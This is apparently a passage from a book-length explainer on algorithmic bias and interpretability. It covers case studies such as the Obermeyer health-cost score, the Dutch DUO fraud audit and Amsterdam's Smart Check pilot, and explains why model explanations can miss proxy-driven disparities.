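American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

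The researchers had far more information about the score than ProPublica had about COMPAS. Their records from 2013 to 2015 covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, and included the insurance claims that went into the score, the scores themselves, and later diagnoses and test results. They also knew what the maker had trained the score to predict.

They tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

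E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

Here *R* is the score and *Y* is an outcome, so the equation holds if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. It held when *Y* was the next year's medical costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The equation did not hold when *Y* was illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

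Both results can be true because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the study, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work, distrust and how doctors treat Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to incur the same costs and get the same score, even though the score did not use race as an input.

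Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The fault lay in the prediction target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The hospital wanted to know which patients needed care, but the score predicted their costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias, and asks developers whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would have passed a conventional validity check because cost is reliable and well measured. It would also have passed an outcome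 audit that used only costs. Broward County's arrest records have the same weakness, but the researchers who studied the hospital's score had a second measure to compare with cost.

An explanation of individual scores would probably not have exposed the problem. Even an accurate one would have listed last year's diagnoses, drugs and bills, which are sensible predictors of cost. The target was much more useful to know, and it was already public. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten popular scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Nobody seems to have connected the two facts and measured the effect on this score.

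To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models with the same method and inputs but different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
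| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the model still identified people with high costs reasonably well. Because only the target changed, this result is stronger evidence about the cause than an explanation of the model could be.

Review by doctors barely helped. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random enrolment of patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.83). If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

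The researchers contacted the maker only after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on past data, and the 2019 paper describes an improved product only as a goal.

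### A fraud check on students who lived near their parents

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a score to decide whose living arrangements to check. Nobody trained this model on past cases. It was a short formula with a few lookup tables:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + a small correction)

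The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses to 0.8 for university. An 18-year-old on one of those vocational courses who lived 500 metres from her parents would score 1.2 × 100 = 120, above the 80-point threshold for "very high risk". A 22-year-old university student living 100 kilometres from home would score 0.8 × 15 = 12. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority later found that these risk factors were based on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

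The formula was about as easy to read as a model can be, but the disparity lasted more than a decade. Staff had some warning, since it was known as early as 2010 that DUO employees mainly picked vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The public learned of the problem in June 2023, when the broadcaster NOS and the investigative newsroom Investico reported what lawyers had told them about accused students. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* reports that 97% of these students had migrant backgrounds. That figure comes from cases that reached a lawyer, so it doesn't measure how often DUO checked each group. But the education minister found it alarming enough to suspend the score and order random checks.

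DUO then commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit. DUO had no record of students' origins, so the auditors used group totals from the national statistics office on where more than 300,000 grant recipients and their parents were born, without seeing any individual student's background.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. Students in the non-European group received a "high risk" score 2.0 times as often. DUO's staff, who reviewed the scores, chose students from this group for visits 6.2 times as often. Among students with a high-risk score, staff chose them 5.5 times as often.

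Much of the disparity therefore arose after scoring, so even a complete explanation of the formula would not have revealed it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced. It suggests that work instructions could have caused this disparity, for example by excluding student houses from home visits.

Students of non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. The audit couldn't determine whether they broke the rules more often, because DUO had checked them much more often and its random sample was too small.

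### Searching for bias without data on origin

Many auditors can't get help from a statistics office. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the DUO files to test a tool for auditors without this help. The tool doesn't use protected attributes. It divides people into clusters and looks for one that the model treats unusually badly.

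1. The auditor chooses a measure of bad treatment, in this case a "high risk" rating.
2. The tool starts with all students in one cluster and splits them in two, grouping students who have similar education, age and distance from their parents.
3. It then splits the cluster in which the measure varies most. If a share *p* of a cluster is rated high risk, the standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is largest when *p* is one half.
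4. It repeats this until any further split would leave a cluster below a minimum size.
5. The auditor checks the clusters on the 20% of students held out at the start. The tool looks for clusters that differ, so without fresh data it could mistake noise for bias.

For 2014, the tool sorted 214,599 students into three clusters. Holstege and colleagues then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

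| Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% | All at university, mostly far from their parents |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More often in higher professional education |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education and near their parents |

The cluster with the highest share of high-risk ratings also had by far the highest estimated share of students of non-European background. Data from 2019 gave a similar result with two clusters.

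This is encouraging, but DUO's score was an easy test because the tool grouped students by the same three inputs that the score used. The tool largely reproduced the scoring table, and anyone who read that table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would get high scores. Neither the table nor the clusters show that these students often have parents from outside Europe. An auditor would need to know that already or get the figures elsewhere.

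The clusters also probably missed a good part of the disparity. The figures in the table imply that non-European students were rated high risk about 1.5 times as often as everyone else, assuming background made no difference to ratings within a cluster. Algorithm Audit's direct comparison gave 2.0, although its comparison group was slightly different, consisting of students of Dutch origin. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it can't establish unlawful discrimination. The tool might be more useful on a model with dozens of inputs, where nobody could guess the worst-treated group from the formula.

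The comparison by origin led the government to apologise. In October 2024, a court threw out DUO's evidence against a student because the selection had been indirectly discriminatory. The government then set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people, according to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024).

The state has since accepted liability for damages as well. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament, announces offers of €500 to students who had only received a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those who had also lost money. The minister expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to students who did live with their parents, because the state obtained the evidence against them unlawfully too.

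### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of scandal and followed much of the surveys' advice. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the file to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

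The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose curves show what each input adds to a score. The model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check made it transparent which data had led to a decision to investigate.

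In 2023, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for the code and documents for its welfare fraud algorithm, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The city sent back counts of right and wrong flags for eight ways of grouping applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust and that the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

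The city had decided to compare groups by the share of all their applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. When it first tested the model in 2022, that share was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. As with COMPAS, another measure gave the opposite result, since 39.6% of the flags on Dutch citizens were wrong, compared with 33.3% of those on other applicants.

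The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the 3,400 past investigations used to train it. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had merited investigation, compared with half of all other applicants. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.25 makes the algorithm learn as if the split were 50 to 50. This makes it less likely to penalise inputs that merely correlate with a non-Western nationality. The city adjusted the weights for Western applicants in the opposite direction.

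In a retest, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In mid-2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the applicants.

| Who screened the applications | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
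|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (by about 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, retest | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The pilot also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

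Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. The meaning of a "wrong" flag is also uncertain, because the city relied on its own investigators to decide which applications had deserved a closer look, and it admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If investigators are harsher on one group, they will count some of its false flags as correct.

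### What the readable model showed

The city could see which inputs raised an applicant's score, and that nationality was not one of them. The reporters could invent an applicant and watch the model calculate a score. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, although it could have made that case with only a list of the inputs.

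Counting wrong flags by group exposed the bias against non-Western applicants, which the curves did not reveal. A curve can show that having many registered addresses raises a score, but finding out which groups have many addresses requires looking at the applicants. Counting could expose bias only for the groups that somebody chose to count. The first model also wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because it never checked whether applicants had children, but Lighthouse Reports checked and found it.

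The pilot is even stronger evidence against relying on the curves. The city apparently used the same reweighted model in the retest and the pilot, so the curves would have been identical, but the applicants were different and the gap between men and women reversed. Examining the model alone could not have shown whether its errors would favour men or women in the next group of applicants.

Choosing an interpretable model did not prevent hidden bias in Amsterdam. This is only one case, and without a black-box model trained on the same files for comparison, it is impossible to say whether interpretability prevented other faults. Interpretability may also have made the city more willing to let outsiders examine its work.

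### What people concluded from Amsterdam

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the very different lessons drawn by the people involved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, thought it had perhaps been a mistake to start with such a complicated system, and said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

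Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a point, since the DUO audit found that the disparity grew when employees chose whom to visit. But Amsterdam's model did no better than its caseworkers, so the caseworkers' biases are a weak reason to keep the model, though the old process still needs fixing.

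Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. The widening gap for parents partly supports his warning. His deeper objection is that a city shouldn't use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, however well the model performs. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council also opposed the project from the start. The council considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the technical protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all, which no bias test can settle.

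A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism went further in 2026 and urged the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission recommends checking either everyone or a random sample. If a score could identify offenders, random checks would catch fewer of them per visit. But random checks would show how often each group breaks the rules, which Algorithm Audit could not determine from DUO's records.

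## Why an explanation can miss a bias

Amsterdam's curves were accurate, but nobody could tell from them which groups the model wrongly flagged most often. The same problem can arise with any explanation of how a model uses its inputs, because a group disparity also depends on how those inputs differ between groups. Post hoc explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another, and different methods can produce different explanations of the same decision.

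### Proxies

Suppose a lender uses a model that approves every applicant who lives in one district and rejects everyone else. Of 100 applicants in group A, 80 live in the district, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, although the model gives group membership a weight of zero.

A feature attribution describes this model correctly but doesn't reveal the bias. The average approval rate is 50%, so for each approved applicant SHAP assigns +50 percentage points to the district and 0 to group membership. Collier's test at St George's wouldn't detect the bias either, because changing an applicant's group but not the address would change no decisions. The address is a proxy for the protected attribute, and researchers call the overlap between the two redundant encoding.

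Zero attribution to a protected attribute neither guarantees equal outcomes nor is required for them. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have credit scores above 600. A single cutoff at 600 gives unequal approval rates without using group membership. To approve 60% of both groups, the lender would need a lower cutoff for group B, and group membership would then receive a clear attribution. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that some papers nevertheless treat low attribution as a guarantee of equal approval rates. It adds that using a protected attribute can make a model fairer. This could help when richer students can pay for coaching and retake an admissions test, because the same score may then predict different college results in different groups.

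One reply is to use a method that takes correlations into account. To work out what the model would predict from group membership alone, SHAP has to fill in the missing address. A common shortcut draws the address from all applicants, which gives 50% for either group. A correlation-aware version draws it from applicants in the same group, which gives 80% for group A. For a group A applicant who lives in the district, the correlation-aware version works out like this:

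| Order in which SHAP reveals the inputs | Group membership | District |
|---|---|---|
| Group, then district | +30 | +20 |
| District, then group | 0 | +50 |
| Average | +15 | +35 |

The 15 points show a link between group membership and approval, but they are assigned to an input that the model never uses. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS has the same problem. A value of 0 means that the model ignores group membership, while a value of 15 means that group membership helps to predict the address. Both versions are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which one produced the number could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

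Causal methods divide the influence of a protected attribute into a direct part and a part that runs through other inputs. Here the direct part is zero, and the whole 60-point gap runs through the address. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about why people live where they do. If landlords kept group B out of the district, the gap is an effect of group membership. An analyst who thinks people chose where to live might call the same gap legitimate. The 200 application forms are consistent with both explanations. Deck and colleagues also cite the more basic objection that some traits a causal diagram treats as effects of sex are part of what sex means in society. If so, it may make little sense to ask what would happen if only a person's sex were different.

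The attribution does include the district, so anyone who knows where the two groups live can infer the bias, much as reporters did with Amazon's delivery map. This is easy with one input but much harder with 15 that are each weakly related to group membership.

### Surrogates that fail one group

The lender's attribution was accurate, but a surrogate's errors can fall mostly on one group. Suppose a black box classifies 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The surrogate matches the black box for all 900 people outside the minority but for only 60 of the 100 in it. Its fidelity is 96% overall but 60% for the minority.

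Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove how such errors distort a disparity. Let *B* be the black box's decision about a person (1 for a flag, 0 for none), *E* the surrogate's decision, and *ε* = *E* − *B* the surrogate's error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

disparity in surrogate − disparity in black box = mean *ε* for the minority − mean *ε* for the others

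If the black box flags 50 of the 100 minority members and 180 of the 900 others, the rates are 50% and 20%, a disparity of 30 points. Suppose the surrogate's 40 errors are all minority members whom the black box flags and the surrogate passes. The surrogate then flags only 10% of the minority and appears to favour them by 10 points. If the errors were instead 20 wrong passes and 20 wrong flags, the surrogate would show the correct disparity with the same number of errors. So uneven fidelity hides a bias when the errors lean in one direction, but not when they cancel out.

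Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four standard datasets. The table shows how many percentage points lower LIME's fidelity was for the worst-served group than on average.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
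| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large only for neural networks, and only on two of the four datasets. Surrogates for the whole model, such as small decision trees, had gaps of up to 13.5 points, again on the bar exam data. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its attributions always add up to the model's prediction. But gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few inputs, as people usually do to keep an explanation readable.

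The group with the least faithful explanations isn't always the minority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes and was 6.9 points below average for the worse-served sex. This implies that the worse-served group made up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues as showing that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, but Deck and colleagues describe that paper as presenting a method for measuring how much each input contributes to unfairness.

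In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six attribution methods on three datasets. To measure fidelity, they held the five inputs with the largest attributions fixed, made small random changes to the rest, and recorded how far the prediction moved. A large movement means the explanation left out something important. They also measured how stable the explanations were and how many inputs each one used. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about eight. Most of these differences were in fidelity or the number of inputs. A difference in the number of inputs may be harmless, since a model might really use more inputs for one group.

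*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, found differences far more often. It mostly used pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". Of its 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a significant gender difference in the quality of the explanation. The differences remained in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, which suggests that biased training data isn't the only cause. But those models were trained to identify gender, so the gendered words determined the correct answer. The differences were less frequent where gender mattered less to the prediction.

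The two percentages aren't comparable. Dhaini and colleagues tested many individual explanations in each run, enough to detect very small differences, while Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group. Dhaini and colleagues also report that 54.8% of the time, the difference was both significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect.

Simulations suggest some causes of these gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) trained models on simulated data for 20,000 people and explained the models with LIME. Shrinking one group to 5% of the training data had little effect, with gaps of at most 1.6 points. The gap grew to 27.6 points for a neural network when an input was related to the outcome differently in each group, as it would be if long working hours predicted default in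 one group and repayment in the other. Letting the network use group membership reduced this gap, so deleting a protected attribute, a common precaution against discrimination, can make explanations less equal. But including the attribute made the gaps larger in simulations where the outcome didn't depend on group membership once the other inputs were known.

Better training helps somewhat. Balagopalan and colleagues modified LIME to give extra weight to the examples it had got wrong, which reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting decision trees mostly didn't help. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer and estimated that relying on unequal explanations would lead to wrong decisions for more than 200 of 60,000 applicants. They took the officer's behaviour from experiments on a different task,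 so this figure is only an illustration.

Reporting fidelity separately for each group would show where it is uneven, but anyone who can do this has the model's decisions and everyone's group membership, and so can calculate the disparity in those decisions directly. Uneven fidelity is most dangerous for a reader who has only the surrogate and can do neither check.

### Several reasons for one decision

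Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has missed payments or lives outside the district. An applicant to whom both apply asks why the lender refused her. Here are three ways to calculate the answer:

- Take away each fact in turn. She would still be refused without the missed payments, and also with a better address, so each fact scores 0%.
- Start with an applicant to whom neither applies, and add one fact. Either is enough for a refusal, so each scores 100%.
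- Average over both orders, as SHAP does. Each scores 50%.

None of these answers is wrong, but they address different questions, and the choice between them affects whether anyone notices the address. An auditor who saw only the first would conclude that the address didn't matter. The applicant might read the third, pay off her debts, apply again and be refused again. Dhaini and colleagues used four measures of how faithful an explanation is, partly because such measures often disagree. One removes the words that an explanation marks as important, and another keeps only those words.

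Methods that rely on random sampling can give different explanations when run twice on the same case. In Dai and colleagues' tests this problem was usually minor, and only one of the six methods often gave noticeably different explanations.

Equally accurate models can make the same decisions using different information. Suppose the 100 people in the first lender's files who live outside the district are the same 100 who have missed a payment. A model that uses the address and a model that uses missed payments will then approve the same people, with the same 60-point gap between groups. An explanation based on the address will look suspicious, while one based on missed payments will look ordinary. An accurate explanation of either model wouldn't reveal that the other exists.

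Disagreement between explanations can be a useful warning if somebody calculates more than one. It is also easier to resolve when the question is specific, such as whether this applicant would get the loan if only her address were different, or if both facts were different. Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions directly. Rudin would give the applicant the rule itself, and objects that a black box with a separate explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The rule would settle how the lender decides, but not how much of the refusal to blame on the address, because that depends on which of the three calculations a person prefers.

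### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed the research on explanations and fairness. They began with 1,003 records in September 2022, narrowed them to 122 papers and followed citations until they had 175. They sorted the papers' claims into seven types.

| Claim about explanations | Typical support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| They make models fairer in general | An intuition that people must understand a decision for it to be fair | People can understand a model completely and still find it unfair |
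| They let people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | Methods that measure reliance on protected attributes | Low attribution doesn't imply equal outcomes |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | Methods that divide a disparity among inputs or causes | The results depend on assumptions about causes and about which people are alike |
| They help people reduce unfairness | Demonstrations in which developers drop inputs or retrain models | Proxies remain, and the changes may erase patterns that help a minority |
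| They help people judge whether a model is fair | Some experiments, with results that depend on the setting | An auditor who cares about outcomes may not need them, and they can mislead |
| They make people feel that a model is fair | Tentative evidence, with many mixed results | People may come to accept an unfair model |
| They help people apply their own ideas of fairness | Proposals and design workshops | People may rely on a model too much or too little |

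Deck and colleagues take some of their examples from the surveys that popularized interpretability. They illustrate the first claim with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' description of explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness" in models. For the fifth, they quote Adadi and Berrada, who expected explainable AI to provide a provable way to defend decisions as fair.

The review finds three common faults in the literature. Many claims are too vague to test. Many rest on an undefended idea of fairness, such as the assumption that using a protected attribute is always wrong. Others rely on a method for something it can't do, such as using attributions to check for equal outcomes. The review also notes that a model's owner can present harmless-looking explanations for a biased model.

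This review was qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how often an explanation would reveal a bias in practice. But its objections to the second and third claims are strong, because they rest on arithmetic like the lender's and not on a count of studies. Deck and colleagues still consider explanations one tool among many, and ask researchers to specify the kind of explanation, the standard of fairness, how the explanation serves that standard, and who benefits.

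### When the explanation itself is unfair

Some recent work treats explanations themselves as a possible source of unfairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of two loan applicants who are alike except for their group. The lender approves both, so an audit of approvals would find nothing wrong, but the explanations show that its model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

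The survey proposes a general definition. Explanations are fair if people with the same relevant facts get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group:

P(*E* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *b*)

Here *E* is the explanation, *X* is the relevant facts, and *a* and *b* are two groups. The survey traces violations to three sources. The model may have learned different patterns for different groups, the explanation method may approximate the model less well for one group, or one group may find the resulting advice harder to follow. For example, advice to move to the district is of little use to someone if landlords there turn them away.

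The definition has two weaknesses. First, the explanations in the survey's own example differ because the model treats the two applicants differently, which an accurate explanation should show. Making the explanations more alike without changing the model would hide the bias. Second, the definition excludes proxies from the relevant facts, so it can detect a proxy only after somebody has recognised it as one. The first lender fails the test if an analyst excludes the district as a proxy, but passes if the analyst counts it as relevant, because everyone in the district gets the same explanation.

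Language models raise a further problem because they can write justifications in ordinary prose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these justifications across demographic groups on eight measures and reports significant differences on all of them. The largest differences were in vocabulary complexity and hedging, both more than 0.8 standard deviations from zero. These figures may exaggerate the problem. The paper tests whether the typical difference is greater than zero, and if it ignores the direction of each difference, ordinary variation between any two answers would also count as a difference. Comparing pairs of answers about the same group would show how much variation is normal.

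### Combining explanations with outcome records

An explanation is more useful to someone who also has outcome records. If an audit has found the first lender's 60-point gap, the auditor next needs to find which input produced it. Pi (2023) notes in *Beyond XAI* that SHAP values can divide such a gap among a model's inputs. In the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, the district contributes +50 points for each resident and −50 for everyone else. That averages +30 for group A and −30 for group B, so the district accounts for all 60 points. The auditor can then check the address before income or debts, and retrain the model without the address to see whether the gap closes.

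The correlation-aware version would instead assign 30 points to the district and 30 to group membership. The approvals determine the total, so it stays the same, but the division depends on the method. The division is better treated as a lead to follow up than as a finding about the cause.

Explanations can also help when the outcomes look equal. Suppose a model's use of addresses favours group A and its use of job histories favours group B by the same amount. The approval rates may match, and an outcome audit would find no disparity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this situation that trains a second model to guess each person's group from the SHAP values alone. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are identical.

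The lender that uses only the district would also fail the test, because guessing "group A" for every applicant with +50 and "group B" for every applicant with −50 would be right for 160 of the 200. But a lender that used only missed payments would fail too if one group had missed more of them. Someone would still have to decide whether missed payments are a fair reason to refuse a loan.

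## Controlled tests with known biases

Relevance maps led researchers to the copyright tag on horse pictures, but nobody knows how many other cues the same maps missed, because missed cues go unreported. To count the misses, researchers need to know in advance which cues the model relies on. So some researchers train a model to rely on a cue they choose, confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation reveals it.

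### Planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it

An older way to test an explanation is to delete the inputs it marks as important and see how far the model's score falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* that deleting inputs at random can lower the score even more. One example used a model that looks for security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of the code that a popular attribution method ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Code with pieces missing is unlike the code the model learned from, so almost any deletion can change its answer.

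A planted cue avoids this problem because the experimenters know what the explanation should highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple version. The experimenters pasted a coloured square into the corner of some dog pictures and trained a small network to tell dogs, ships and cars apart. They then pasted the square onto pictures of ships. They repeated this with 17 shares of marked dog pictures, from none to all. As the share rose, the network misclassified more of the marked ships and more of the unmarked dogs.

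Checking whether a model relies on a cue matters because the cue can be present in the training data without affecting the model's predictions. If the experimenters skipped this check, they might wrongly count it as a failure when an explanation omitted a cue that the model didn't use.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of this kind. They imagined an engineer who had to check a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays and didn't know that it relied on a hospital's tag. To recreate her problem, they trained models on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the images of a single class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not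 reached puberty.

They confirmed reliance with a spurious score:

score = P(model predicts class *j* with the cue added | it predicted another class without it)

Here *j* is the class that goes with the cue. If the model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

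They made relevance maps with four feature attribution methods and compared the maps using a standard index of visual similarity. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age. Guided backpropagation has its own columns because it behaved differently from the other three methods.

| Maps compared | A high value means | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
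|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue | The method finds a known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on images without the cue | Nothing warns a user who doesn't know the cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Normal and spurious models, both on images with the cue | The normal model looks faulty too | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

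All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, and none of them highlighted the blur. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but its maps looked much the same whether or not the model used the tag. Earlier research found that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's later layers, which may explain the similarity.

The false alarms are the most worrying result for anyone who already suspects a model of relying on a particular cue. On the dog pictures, the simplest method's maps matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it, which is why the horse classifier's map needed the Ferrari test to back it up.

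The figures for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning, but for three of the four the similarity is weak, so the two models' maps did differ. The engineer couldn't use that difference because she has no normal model to compare hers with. Two normal models trained separately might also produce rather different maps, and comparing them would help to interpret the 0.37.

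This test also assumes that the person inspecting the model looks only at images without the cue. The tag on the horse pictures was common enough that anyone who looked through enough maps would see it, which may explain how the maps exposed it. That example gives less reason to expect maps to expose rare cues, or cues like the blur that maps don't show even when they are present.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, the user collects images that share a feature, such as a tag, and the method measures how strongly the model's prediction of a class depends on that feature. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. If the user tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the spurious model looked normal. An automatic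 version cuts images into pieces and treats each piece as a candidate concept, but it picked out the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

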